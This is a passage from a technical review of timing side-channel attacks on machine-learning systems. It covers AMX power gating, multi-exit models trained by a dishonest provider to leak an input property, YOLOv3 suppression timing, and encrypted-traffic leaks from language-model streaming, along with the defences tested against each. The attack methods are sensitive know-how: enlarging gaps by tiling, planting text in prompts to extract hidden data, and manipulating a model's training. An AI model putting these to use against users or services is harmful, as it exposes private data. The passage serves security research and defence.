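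No published work therefore demonstrates membership inference over a network through AMX power gating. NC State's press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), describes an attacker "with access to a server" and says that the attack works without physical access. The attacker could log in remotely, but their program still has to run on the same core as the model.

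### Defences and their costs

An operator can remove the timing gap by keeping AMX in one state all the time. According to the 2025 paper, keeping the unit warm uses more power, while keeping it cold slows computation. An operator can instead reset the unit on every context switch, when the core moves from one program to another. The next program then always starts with AMX in its coldest state, whatever the previous program did.

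| Defence | Extra power | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 12% | none |
| Always in cold state 1 | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Always in cold state 2 | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always in cold state 4 | none | 35% |
| Reset, fewer than 10 switches a second | under 2% | under 2% |
| Reset, about 1,000 switches a second | 11.6% | 30% |

The documents give similar overhead ranges for different defences. The shorter 2025 paper and the Thor study both give 2.59% to 12.33% for keeping the unit warm, depending on the state. The main 2025 paper gives 2% to 12% for resetting on context switches, depending on how often they happen. The 2026 article gives 2% to 12% for keeping the unit warm, but describes this overhead as depending on the rate of context switches. That seems to be a mix-up, because context switches shouldn't affect a unit that never cools. The 2025 figures make more sense, with about 12% for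 a unit that is always warm and an overhead for resetting that grows with the number of switches.

A 12% overhead also looks too high given the power measurements, since 142.08 watts is only 2.59% more than 138.49. The researchers probably used a different baseline for the 12% figure. For the power measurements, they compared each program with an identical one without the AMX instruction, and that difference could be larger than the difference between the warm and cold states.

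As a defence, the researchers recommend resetting on context switches, which adds little overhead on a server with few switches. This protects against an observer on the same core, because the observer's program can run only after a switch. According to the 2026 article, it does not stop the remote memory attack. That attack's requests all go to the same server program, so the core might not switch to another program between them.

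Lenovo released a firmware update for the test server in June 2024. Kalyanapu and colleagues call it a mitigation in the main 2025 paper, but the shorter paper says it reduced the leak "inadvertently". Both 2025 papers say the update stops attacks that use states 3, 4 or 5, but the slides and the 2026 article say it removed only the two coldest states. The slides report that version 9.5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux has the same effect.

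According to the slides, the update stops the remote attack but not the attacks on models, because those work with the remaining states. However, the update may only slow the remote attack. If the 6,000-cycle state remains, the largest gap is about 30% of what it was, so an observer would need about 11 times as many measurements, or roughly 5,500 per bit instead of 500.

Software updates from Lenovo and Red Hat can remove part of this hardware flaw, though one of the researchers argues in the press release that an update can't simply fix a flaw of this kind.

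Detecting the attack is also hard. In tests, three programs that look for attacks in a processor's activity counters recognised 63% to 100% of earlier attacks, including NetSpectre, but only 6% to 10% of GateBleed attacks, even after retraining on GateBleed examples. Most cache attacks must repeatedly flush or fill the cache, whereas a GateBleed observer only waits for AMX to power down and then runs one ordinary multiplication.

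### Models trained to leak through their exits

In the GateBleed tests, the observer used whatever connection already existed between exits and training data. Tian and colleagues showed that a dishonest cloud provider could create a much stronger connection by manipulating a multi-exit model before customers use it. The provider then times each request at the server to work out which exit the model used, which does not involve AMX or power gating.

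The provider in this scenario supplies the model and the server but can't see the customers' inputs or the model's answers, for example because the model runs inside an enclave. The provider wants to know whether each input has some property, which may be unrelated to the model's task. A model that estimates age from photographs could reveal whether the person is a white man.

The provider trains the model so that inputs with the property leave at one chosen exit and other inputs leave elsewhere. Training normally pushes a classifier towards a probability of 1 for the correct answer. At the chosen exit, the provider keeps this target for inputs with the property but lowers it for all others. In one ten-class setting, the lower target was 0.4, with the remaining 0.6 divided among the other nine classes. The model exits only when its confidence is above 0.9, so inputs without the property usually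 continue past this exit. At earlier exits, the provider reverses these targets so that inputs with the property don't leave too soon. A second term in the training objective widens the difference in confidence between the two groups.

The researchers tested ten properties on four image datasets. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that had the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that the provider flagged.

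| Dataset and property | Share of inputs with the property | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals, greyscale image | 10.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Faces, white man | 14.5% | 96.4% | 79.5% |
| Faces, older person | 19.3% | 89.4% | 50.2% |
| Breast tissue, adenosis (a benign condition) | 6.6% | 43.1% | 53.6% |

The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.73. The best method that did not manipulate the model reached 0.25. A customer would have little reason to suspect the manipulation, because it reduced the model's accuracy on its real task by less than 1.3 percentage points and in most cases barely slowed it.

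These figures assume that the provider knows which exit the model used. Tian and colleagues tested this assumption with real timings on an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and in an Intel SGX enclave on an Alibaba cloud server. Neighbouring exits were at least 0.26 milliseconds apart on the GPU and 1.04 milliseconds apart in the enclave, which ran more slowly. A single timing identified the exit with more than 99% accuracy on both. Using real GPU timings instead of the known exits changed precision, recall and F1 by less than 1.6 percentage points.

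All of these timings were measured on the server itself. But 0.26 milliseconds is about 17 times the 15 microseconds of noise on Kalyanapu and colleagues' network, so an on-path observer might be able to use a single answer to identify the exit if the server adds little noise of its own. The researchers did not test this.

They tested two defences, letting the model ignore some early exits at random and adding a random delay after each exit (in simulation). Both made the attack less accurate but lost some of the time saved by exiting early. Padding every answer to the length of a full run would hide the exit from a provider who only times requests, but would remove the time saving. A provider who controls the server could also run a program on the same core and time AMX directly, since Kalyanapu and colleagues found that its power states remain visible when the code runs inside an SGX enclave.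 Neither team tried combining the two attacks.

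## An object detector timed over a VPN

An object detector does more work on some pictures than on others, which can produce a far larger timing gap than a cache miss or a sleeping circuit. Biton and colleagues measured this gap on the YOLOv3 detector, first on the machine running it and then through a VPN (an encrypted network connection). Someone who sends queries can use the timing to learn how confident the detector was, which many services leave out of their answers.

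### How suppression removes duplicate boxes

A detector marks each object in a picture with a box and a label. Its neural network proposes many boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates.

In each round of suppression, the algorithm moves the highest-scoring box to the final answer and compares it with every remaining box. For each pair, it divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one of them 20 pixels further to the right, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If the ratio is above a set limit, such as 0.5, the algorithm deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate. The rounds continue until no boxes are left.

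Each round yields one detected object, so a picture with o objects takes o rounds. Each round compares the chosen box with at most B others, where B is the number of boxes that passed the confidence threshold. The work therefore grows as o × B, though the exact number of comparisons is lower because each round leaves fewer boxes for the next.

### From confidence to run time

Suppose the network proposes six boxes around a dog and the confidence threshold is 0.6. In a sharp photograph, the boxes score 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.64, and all six pass. Blurring the photograph lowers every score by 0.2, so only three pass. Both photographs produce the same answer, one box labelled "dog", but suppression takes five comparisons for the sharp one and two for the blurred one.

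If a comparison takes one microsecond, the timing gap is three microseconds. The observer can enlarge the gap by tiling, or sending a picture that repeats the dog in a grid. A 3 × 3 grid of the sharp photograph has 54 boxes. The first round makes 53 comparisons and deletes five duplicates, the second makes 47, and all nine rounds make 261. In general, k copies with b boxes each need b × k(k + 1)/2 − k comparisons.

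The last column of the table uses the error formula for two known means, with the 15 microseconds of noise that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured over a single-hop connection.

| Picture | Comparisons, sharp | Comparisons, blurred | Timing gap | Measurements for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 5 | 2 | 3 µs | 541 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 261 | 126 | 135 µs | 1 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 7,301 | 3,626 | 3,675 µs | 1 |

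Nine copies make the gap 45 times larger, not nine times, because the grid increases both the number of rounds and the number of boxes in each round. The network noise stays about the same, since the jitter on a message doesn't depend on how long the server computes. A grid may take longer to upload than a single photograph, but the observer compares grids with other grids. Unlike repeating a request, which can only average out noise, tiling increases the gap itself.

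### Measurements on the detector's own machine

Biton and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on a machine with an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and six processor cores. They timed the neural network and the suppression step separately on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Across 1,500 photographs with up to 50 objects each, the neural network took about the same time whatever the picture contained. Suppression time and total time both rose roughly in line with the number of objects.

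They then cropped photographs so that each showed a single object and compared the number of boxes with the suppression time. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that more boxes always took longer. Tiling raised it to 0.86 for a 3 × 3 grid and 0.90 for a 7 × 7 grid.

These increases look small next to the growth in the gap because a rank correlation can't exceed 1 and tiling doesn't remove every source of variation. The time needed to compare two boxes varies slightly with their size, and this variation grows with the gap. The detector may also miss some of the copies.

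There is less evidence for the link between confidence and run time. The researchers chose 12 photographs with different confidence scores and tiled 140 copies of each into a single picture. Confidence and run time were strongly related across the tiled pictures.

### Subtracting the neural network's time

An observer who queries the detector sees only the total time and has to separate suppression from the rest. Biton and colleagues did this with all-black images. The detector finds nothing in them, so suppression takes almost no time and the neural network accounts for nearly all of the total. They timed 78 black images, from slightly larger than 416 × 416 pixels to four times that size, and fitted a straight line that predicts the neural network's time from the image size. Subtracting this prediction from the total time for a real photograph gives an estimate of the suppression time.

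Over a network, the same subtraction also removes the average travel time, because the black images take the same route. But a black image compresses to a much smaller file than a photograph of the same dimensions, so if the observer sends compressed files over a slow connection, part of the photograph's upload time stays in the estimate.

### The VPN test

For the remote test, a Python program sent pictures over the VPN to a server running YOLOv3 and timed each reply. The client and server both ran on Intel Core i7 processors. The estimated suppression times were close to the real ones. The correlation between the estimates and the number of boxes was high, "just slightly lower" than in the direct measurements, but Biton and colleagues show it only in plots, without numerical values.

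The small drop can't be attributed to the network alone, because the two tests also differed in hardware and method. The local test used a machine with a graphics card and timed suppression directly, while the remote test used an i7 processor and estimated suppression by subtraction. The researchers don't report the distance between the two ends, the jitter or how often they repeated each request.

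### Hiding an object from the detector

Biton and colleagues tested two uses of the leak, both with timings taken on the machines that ran the detector. The first was to change a picture slightly so that the detector missed the object in it. Attackers who can see confidence scores do this by making small changes and keeping those that lower the score. Biton and colleagues used run time instead. At each step, their program made 20 random variants of the picture, timed a tiled version of each and moved the picture towards the faster ones.

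Across 280 photographs, this search needed clearly smaller changes to hide objects than the same search without timing. It also worked better when the detector initially found more of the tiled copies, as expected if timing was guiding the search.

Biton and colleagues compared their method with a weak baseline. Without timing, the search could use only whether the detector still found the object. The detector nearly always finds it in pictures close to the original, so the search had no information about which variants were better and moved in an essentially random direction. Well-known attacks that use only labels avoid this problem by starting from a picture that already fools the model and working back towards the original. Biton and colleagues did not compare their method with any of these attacks.

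The researchers also don't say how many steps the search needed. Each step takes about 21 timed queries, so network noise would matter more here than in a correlation test, where one bad measurement among hundreds has little effect.

### Recognising a training set

The second use was dataset inference, which is like membership inference but tests whether a whole set of pictures, rather than a single one, was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about their training data, so more boxes should pass the threshold for those pictures and suppression should take longer.

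The researchers trained YOLOv3 to find people, using 2,000 COCO photographs. They then timed it on a machine with an Nvidia Titan Xp card, using those photographs and 2,000 others, each tiled in a 5 × 5 grid. Suppression took 75 seconds or more for 136 of the training photographs (6.8%) and 58 of the others (2.9%). This difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though the researchers chose the 75-second limit after looking at the results.

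The leak reveals little about a single picture, since 93% of the training photographs stayed under the limit. For a set, the observer checks whether the share of very slow pictures is closer to 6.8% or 2.9%. If the observer knows both percentages, about 900 pictures are enough to keep the error rate at or below 1%. Biton and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error rate from the two percentages, but did not try the attack on separate sets.

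The detector's training settings allowed each of the 2,000 photographs to be used up to 192 times. As with the small transformer in the GateBleed tests, a model trained on far more data would probably leak less.

A real service might not allow such long runs either. In a set of 900 training pictures, about 61 would be very slow, and suppression for those alone would take more than an hour. Many web services cut off a request well before 75 seconds. The cut-off would still show that a picture was slow, but training pictures and others might differ less at a shorter limit.

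### Whether the leak is easy to measure over the internet

Biton and colleagues conclude that the leak is "easily measurable, even over an Internet connection". They tested this over a single VPN connection, with no other users on the server, and did not test the effect of congestion. The test covered only the correlation between the number of boxes and time. Their experiments did not show that hiding an object or recognising a training set works remotely.

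The claim is still plausible for the detector they used, because processing times for two tiled pictures differed by whole seconds. Jitter of a few milliseconds hardly matters at that scale, and even heavy congestion would seldom hide the difference. Suppression times of 75 seconds suggest that the comparisons ran one after another in ordinary Python code, some of which the researchers took from a textbook.

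The claim doesn't hold for faster software. With 15 microseconds of noise, one measurement is enough to detect a gap of 0.1 milliseconds. If congestion raised the noise to 20 milliseconds, detecting the same gap would take about 865,000 measurements.

### Faster suppression on other hardware

Most later tests on other hardware come from research on latency attacks, in which an attacker alters an image so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes and slows down. These studies measured how long suppression takes, not what an observer could learn from it, but their results indicate how large the timing gap can be.

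Better code can make suppression much faster even on an ordinary processor. *ASAP-NMS* (2020) reports a routine that uses prior knowledge of the boxes' positions to compare fewer of them, which cut suppression in one detector from 13.6 to 1.2 milliseconds. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) timed the main part of Nvidia's suppression code for YOLOv8 on a T4 graphics card. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which lets many more boxes through, added only about 1.3 milliseconds, raising the time from 1.06 to 2.36 milliseconds.

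That is still nearly 90 times the noise on Kalyanapu and colleagues' connection. The variation also matters to people who only want to compare speeds. *GTR* (2026) averages across 5,000 pictures when it times detectors with suppression on a GPU, because the time depends on the number of boxes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, studied why a faster graphics card doesn't remove the variation. They modelled suppression time as

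T = αC² / S + βC / W

where C is the number of boxes, S is the speed at which the GPU compares them, W is the rate at which data moves between the GPU and the processor, and α and β are constants. The first term has a square because latency attacks create small boxes that barely overlap. Few of them count as duplicates, so the number of objects o is close to the number of boxes B, and o × B is close to B².

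In this model, one more box adds about 2αC / S + β / W. A faster GPU shrinks only the first term. The measurements fit this pattern. Computation took most of the time on small Jetson boards for robots and cameras, while data transfer took most of it on two desktop cards. Suppression was slowest on Intel processors without a GPU.

Wang and colleagues also found that extra boxes add no measurable suppression time until the number of boxes passes a threshold. Ordinary pictures might therefore leak nothing on a fast card, though an observer could try to exceed the threshold by tiling.

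The largest possible gap depends on how many boxes the model can pass to suppression. *Latency NMS Attacks* re-tested four published attacks on seven hardware platforms and 15 versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Its hardware results come from timing suppression on artificial sets of boxes, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. YOLOv5 can pass at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. With those limits, suppression on a CPU could take up to two seconds for YOLOv5 and less than half a second for YOLOv8. On a GPU, it could not exceed the 100 to 500 milliseconds that typical applications tolerate.

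The re-test concludes that the attacks are "just fantasy", but that conclusion is about slowdowns. A delay too short to disturb an application can still be easy to measure. A 10-millisecond gap would make little difference to most users, but it is more than 600 times the noise on a quiet single-hop connection.

### Constant-time suppression

Biton and colleagues considered constant-time suppression as a defence but found it impractical for the usual algorithm, because the slowest case could take minutes or hours in their setup. Random delays have a similar problem, since they would need to be about as long as the variation they are meant to hide.

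Limiting the number of boxes makes the slowest case much shorter. According to the *NMS* documentation, NVIDIA's suppression layer considers only a set number of the highest-scoring boxes. With a limit of 1,000, comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. A constant-time version could fill empty places with dummy boxes and always make all these comparisons, which a GPU can largely do in parallel. On a CPU, at one microsecond each, they would take about half a second.

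The limit has to apply before suppression. Ultralytics' YOLO software also limits the final answer to 300 objects by default, but Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that the software applies this limit only after suppression, so lowering it doesn't reduce the work. Even a limit before suppression doesn't hide differences between pictures that stay below it, unless the software also adds the dummy boxes.

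Choosing the limit is difficult. Wang and colleagues note that a low limit can discard real objects in a crowd or in heavy traffic, while a high one lets false boxes through. In a constant-time version, a high limit would also slow the processing of every picture, including those with a single object. Equal numbers of comparisons still don't guarantee exactly equal times.

### Detectors without suppression

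Biton and colleagues saw more promise in detectors that don't need suppression. These learn during training to propose one box per object, so there are few duplicates to remove. In 2023, such detectors were mostly research models. *YOLOv10* (2024) brought the approach to the YOLO family, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) makes it the default, though the developers were aiming for speed rather than privacy.

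The best evidence that this removes the large timing gap comes from *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026). They altered video frames so that three detectors without suppression, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, reported many false objects. On a Jetson AGX Orin board, the detectors' run time stayed within 1% of normal, even when YOLOv10 reported an average of 238 objects per frame. These detectors evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes for every frame, so the amount of work doesn't depend on what the frame shows.

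A difference of less than 1% rules out a slowdown, but not a timing leak. If a detector takes 10 milliseconds, 1% is 100 microseconds, which an observer on a quiet connection could measure. The experiment wasn't designed to find such small differences, and other causes, such as arithmetic that runs faster on zeros, could still produce them.

In video systems, the tracking step can also vary in time. A tracker follows objects from frame to frame by comparing each new detection with each object already being tracked, so its work grows with the number of detections. In the *TrackFlood* tests, the strongest alterations made the detector and tracker together take up to 13.5 times as long, although the detector had not slowed down. The tracker's time would reveal roughly how many objects the detector reported, but not the duplicate boxes that, in YOLOv3, revealed the detector's confidence.

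Older detectors also remain in use. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) compared YOLO26 with YOLOv8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, for use in fish farming. The smallest YOLO26 model was the fastest, but its design made training harder, and YOLOv8 gave more balanced results overall.

YOLO26 can still use suppression, because the model keeps a second output path that includes it. Some of the software that runs the model on phones and other devices doesn't support an operation that the default path needs. When a developer converts the model for that software, the conversion tool automatically switches to the path with suppression, which could bring back the timing leak.

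## Language model output timed from encrypted traffic

Most language model services send an answer piece by piece, in encrypted packets, while the model is still generating it. An on-path observer can record each packet's arrival time and size. The gaps between packets are usually tens of milliseconds long, over a thousand times the 15 microseconds of noise on Kalyanapu and colleagues' network. One answer can give the observer hundreds of these gaps to measure.

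### Streaming and speculative decoding

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Many services stream the output, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading early. If every token took equally long, the packet times would reveal little beyond the model's speed and the length of the answer.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, makes the timing of the output depend on the text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, in about the time it needs to generate one. The service keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, replaces that token with one from the large model, and starts a new draft from there. If the large model accepts the whole draft, it usually adds one more token.

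Suppose the small model drafts four tokens in 8 milliseconds and the large model checks them in 32. Each round then takes 40 milliseconds and produces between one and five tokens. If one user asks for the numbers from 1 to 50 in order, the small model can predict them perfectly, but if another asks for 50 random numbers, it can predict little more than the commas.

| Time | New tokens, numbers in order | New tokens, random numbers |
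|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 5 | 1 |
| 80 ms | 5 | 2 |
| 120 ms | 5 | 1 |
| 160 ms | 5 | 3 |

After 160 milliseconds, the first user has 20 tokens and the second has seven. If the service sends each token in its own packet, the observer sees bursts of five packets for the first user and one to three for the second. If it sends each round in a single packet, packets arrive every 40 milliseconds for both users, and the observer sees the difference in packet size instead.

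### Two requests told apart by timing

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, carried out the first full study of this leak. They listed 11 ways to make language models more efficient. Three of them, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, speed up all text equally and don't leak. The other eight depend on the text, and five of these had public implementations: speculative decoding, SpecInfer, Medusa, lookahead decoding and consistency language models. (The paper's description of the test setup names a slightly different set.)

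The test server ran FastChat, a program for serving language models, behind a proxy that encrypted the traffic. The user's program ran on a separate cloud machine, where the observer recorded its packets. The program asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. Carlini and Nasr requested only 150 tokens of output so that the length of the answer could not reveal which request was sent. After timing 100 requests in advance, the observer could identify the request almost every time with all five methods.

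Few real observers know that a user will send one of two exact messages. In a more realistic test, the observer had to work out whether a conversation was about medical symptoms or programming. After ten messages, accuracy was between 89.5% and 99.8%, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

An observer who can add text to the user's prompt, such as a company whose app passes users' prompts to another company's model, could learn more. Carlini and Nasr hid a number in the prompt and looked for questions about its first digit that the large model answered correctly but the small one always answered with "no". When the true answer is "yes", the large model rejects the small model's draft, and the next token arrives late. Rewording the question raised the success rate from 56.2% to 97.2%. They calculated these rates from the two models' answers, not from network packets.

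### Results on commercial services

To find out whether commercial services used such methods, Carlini and Nasr gave three releases of GPT-4 easy tasks, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program that recognises prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. The January 2024 release was 10% faster on the easy tasks than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy tasks as on the hard ones.

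They then repeated the test with the two lists of numbers. Even on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of these models, the observer identified the request 94.7% of the time, after timing 250 answers to each request in advance.

On Claude 3 Opus, the accuracy was initially 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps between packets did not always match the gaps between tokens. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so the researchers could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Correcting for the grouped tokens raised the accuracy to 100%.

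The method that had worked on the other interfaces was right less than 30% of the time on the ChatGPT website, so the attack there used a neural network trained on both the times and the sizes of the first 400 packets. It told medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy on GPT-4 and 82% on GPT-4o, and about half the time it correctly identified which of ten languages the answer was in. Because the neural network also used packet sizes, these results don't show what timing alone would have revealed.

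### Network noise and repeated observations

Carlini and Nasr argue that language models are slow enough for an observer to exploit timing differences easily over a network, though when discussing defences they say the attack needs fairly precise timings. They did not deliberately vary the network noise, but one result gives a hint of how much it matters. To work out which of 1,000 questions a user's prompt contained, they added 100 different instructions to it in turn, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", and combined the timings. This identified the question every time. With network latency left out, 20 instructions were enough.

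A passive observer also identified conversation topics more accurately with each reply. But timing profiles can go out of date. Over a month, a profile of Claude stayed accurate, one of GPT-4 slowly got worse, and one of GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared timing with packet size over a real network. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with speculative decoding on an Nvidia A100 GPU in a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The observer recorded 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions, then had to identify which question the user had asked.

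| What the observer used | Low temperature (0.3) | High temperature (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Packet timing | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers to the same question vary. At a high temperature, the answer is different each time, so earlier recordings are less useful.

Wei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of timing to network congestion. They report no timing test without the network, so the noise could also have come from the server. This low accuracy is consistent with the near-perfect accuracy that Carlini and Nasr found, because picking one question out of 50 is much harder than telling two very different requests apart.

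To work out which tokens belonged to the same round, Wei and colleagues added up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Very strong jitter would therefore disturb the packet-size measurement too.

### Packet size and timing in Whisper Leak

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or published *Whisper Leak*, a much larger test of commercial services. They recorded encrypted answers from 28 models and tried to detect conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each of 100 versions of a question on this topic 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, packet times or both.

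Each classifier's score is its average precision over all levels of recall (AUPRC). In this test, guessing scores about 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. The table lists some of the models, each with the best score from the three classifiers.

| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
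| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | 1 | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |

The best score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper gives the threshold as 98%, but only 12 models exceed that in its detailed results.) Most of the leak came from packet size, and adding timing barely improved the highest scores. Timing mattered more when the service sent several tokens together, which hides the length of each one. On Claude 3 Haiku, size and timing were equally informative, and combining them raised the score by 11 points. Across all 28 models, the best scores for timing alone ranged from 57.6% to 85.4%.

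The classifiers may have learned to detect a kind of answer rather than the topic of money laundering. Most of the target questions were versions of "Is money laundering illegal?", which probably get similar answers, while the Quora questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses. Testing the classifiers against other short legal questions would show which of the two they detect.

Timing did better in a 2026 benchmark. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 answers from ten open models and tried to infer which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarizing or writing code. Timing alone gave 55.4% accuracy and packet size alone 49.1%, where guessing would give 16.7%. All features of the response together gave 67.4%. (The abstract gives 76.7%.)

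The researchers ran the models on their own server with Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the packets probably picked up little jitter. They tested whether the attacks still worked when the prompt wording, temperature or number of models changed, but they did not vary the network delay. Their result suggests how much timing could reveal over a connection with little jitter. The timing scores in Whisper Leak are lower and come from real services reached over the internet. The tasks also differ, so jitter may not explain the whole difference.

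Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, from fixing software to analysing contracts. Without size information, an observer could identify the kind of task 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated. Pauses between an agent's requests, for example while it uses a tool, add to what the timing reveals.

### False alarms when the topic is rare

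In the Whisper Leak test, almost half the conversations were about money laundering. An internet provider looking for a rare topic would have to search through far more unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the precision for one target conversation among 10,000 others:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false alarm rate)

If an observer finds half the target conversations and wrongly flags one in 2,340 of the others, the precision is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or about 10.5%. About nine in ten flagged users would have asked about something else.

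For 17 models, the estimated precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, and for eight of these it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. An estimate of 100% means only that the classifier made no false alarms in the test. Even if it had made none on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence, and the precision at a recall of 20% would then be 7%. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that these figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

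At 50% recall, the precision for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus and OpenAI's o1-mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano fell from 100% to exactly 10.5%. One false alarm would produce this drop if the test included a fifth of the Quora questions, so each model's drop seems to come from a single false alarm.

Timing alone would probably not be enough to find a rare topic. It never scored above 85.4%, and for the models whose best overall score was that low, the estimated precision at a recall of 20% was 1% or less. An observer asking a narrower question, such as which of two expected messages a particular person sent, doesn't face this problem.

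### GPUs, other users and proxies

A faster GPU shortens every round, so a timing profile made on one machine may not fit another. If the GPU in the example above were twice as fast, each round would take 20 milliseconds, still far longer than the jitter on a quiet connection. The number of tokens per round would stay the same, because it depends only on whether the two models' predictions match.

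None of these studies timed the same model on two kinds of GPU. On one server, the median gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across the ten models that Pouryousef and colleagues tested. McDonald and Bar Or tested some models at more than one provider. The timing score for GPT-4.1 nano was 77.8% at OpenAI and 85.4% at Microsoft, while DeepSeek R1 scored 65.4% at DeepSeek and 61.0% at Microsoft. The providers' hardware, software and network routes may all have differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the GPU.

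Requests from other users also change the intervals. A GPU usually computes the next token for many users at once, and each round takes longer as more users join. Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server by randomly varying the time per round, and the accuracy of the timing method fell from 14.4% to 6.4%. They left the accuracy for packet size unchanged because they assumed that load doesn't affect it, but did not test this on a busy server.

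Packets may pass through a proxy, a server that forwards traffic, before they reach the user. A proxy that waits for several tokens and sends them together removes the gaps between them, but the packet's size may still show how many there were. DeepSeek's model predicts up to three tokens at a time. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chat website sent each token separately, in visible bursts, while its programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software, put each burst into one packet.

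Zhang and colleagues then tried to identify which of ten medical topics a conversation was about, using only the number of tokens in each burst. Accuracy was 73.3% on the website and 72.6% through the API, so it made almost no difference whether the information came from packet timing or packet size. On GPT-4o's API, where 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, accuracy was 11.0%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 73.0% when the researchers instead used the length of the text in each packet.

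### When providers added padding

Providers began to hide packet sizes in 2024, after *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues) showed that an observer can work out the length of each token from packet sizes and use those lengths to partly reconstruct the text. In March 2024, Cloudflare announced in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that it had added random-length padding to the answers from its two AI services.

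McDonald and Bar Or told the affected providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in an extra field called "obfuscation", and Mistral uses a similar field called "p". According to OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data. Developers who trust their network can switch it off. Anthropic, Google and Alibaba already grouped tokens when McDonald and Bar Or recorded their data, though probably to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy.

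These padding fields change only the size of the packets, not their timing. The table compares them with other defences that researchers have tested.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding by Microsoft | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | a little more data |
| Groups of five tokens, simulated | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | text appears in larger steps |
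| Fake packets, simulated | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | accuracy falls to 2%, the level of guessing | 230 times the text data |
| One packet every 10 ms | Carlini and Nasr | hides the gaps between tokens | 50% to 300% more data, almost no delay |
| One packet every 80 ms | Carlini and Nasr | hides the gaps between tokens | under 10% more data, 4 to 13 ms delay per token |

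The first three rows show results for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because defences reduced its leak unusually little. For most other models, grouping tokens in fives removed much more of the leak. McDonald and Bar Or consider Microsoft's padding enough to make the attack impractical for now, although a score of 92.9% is still high.

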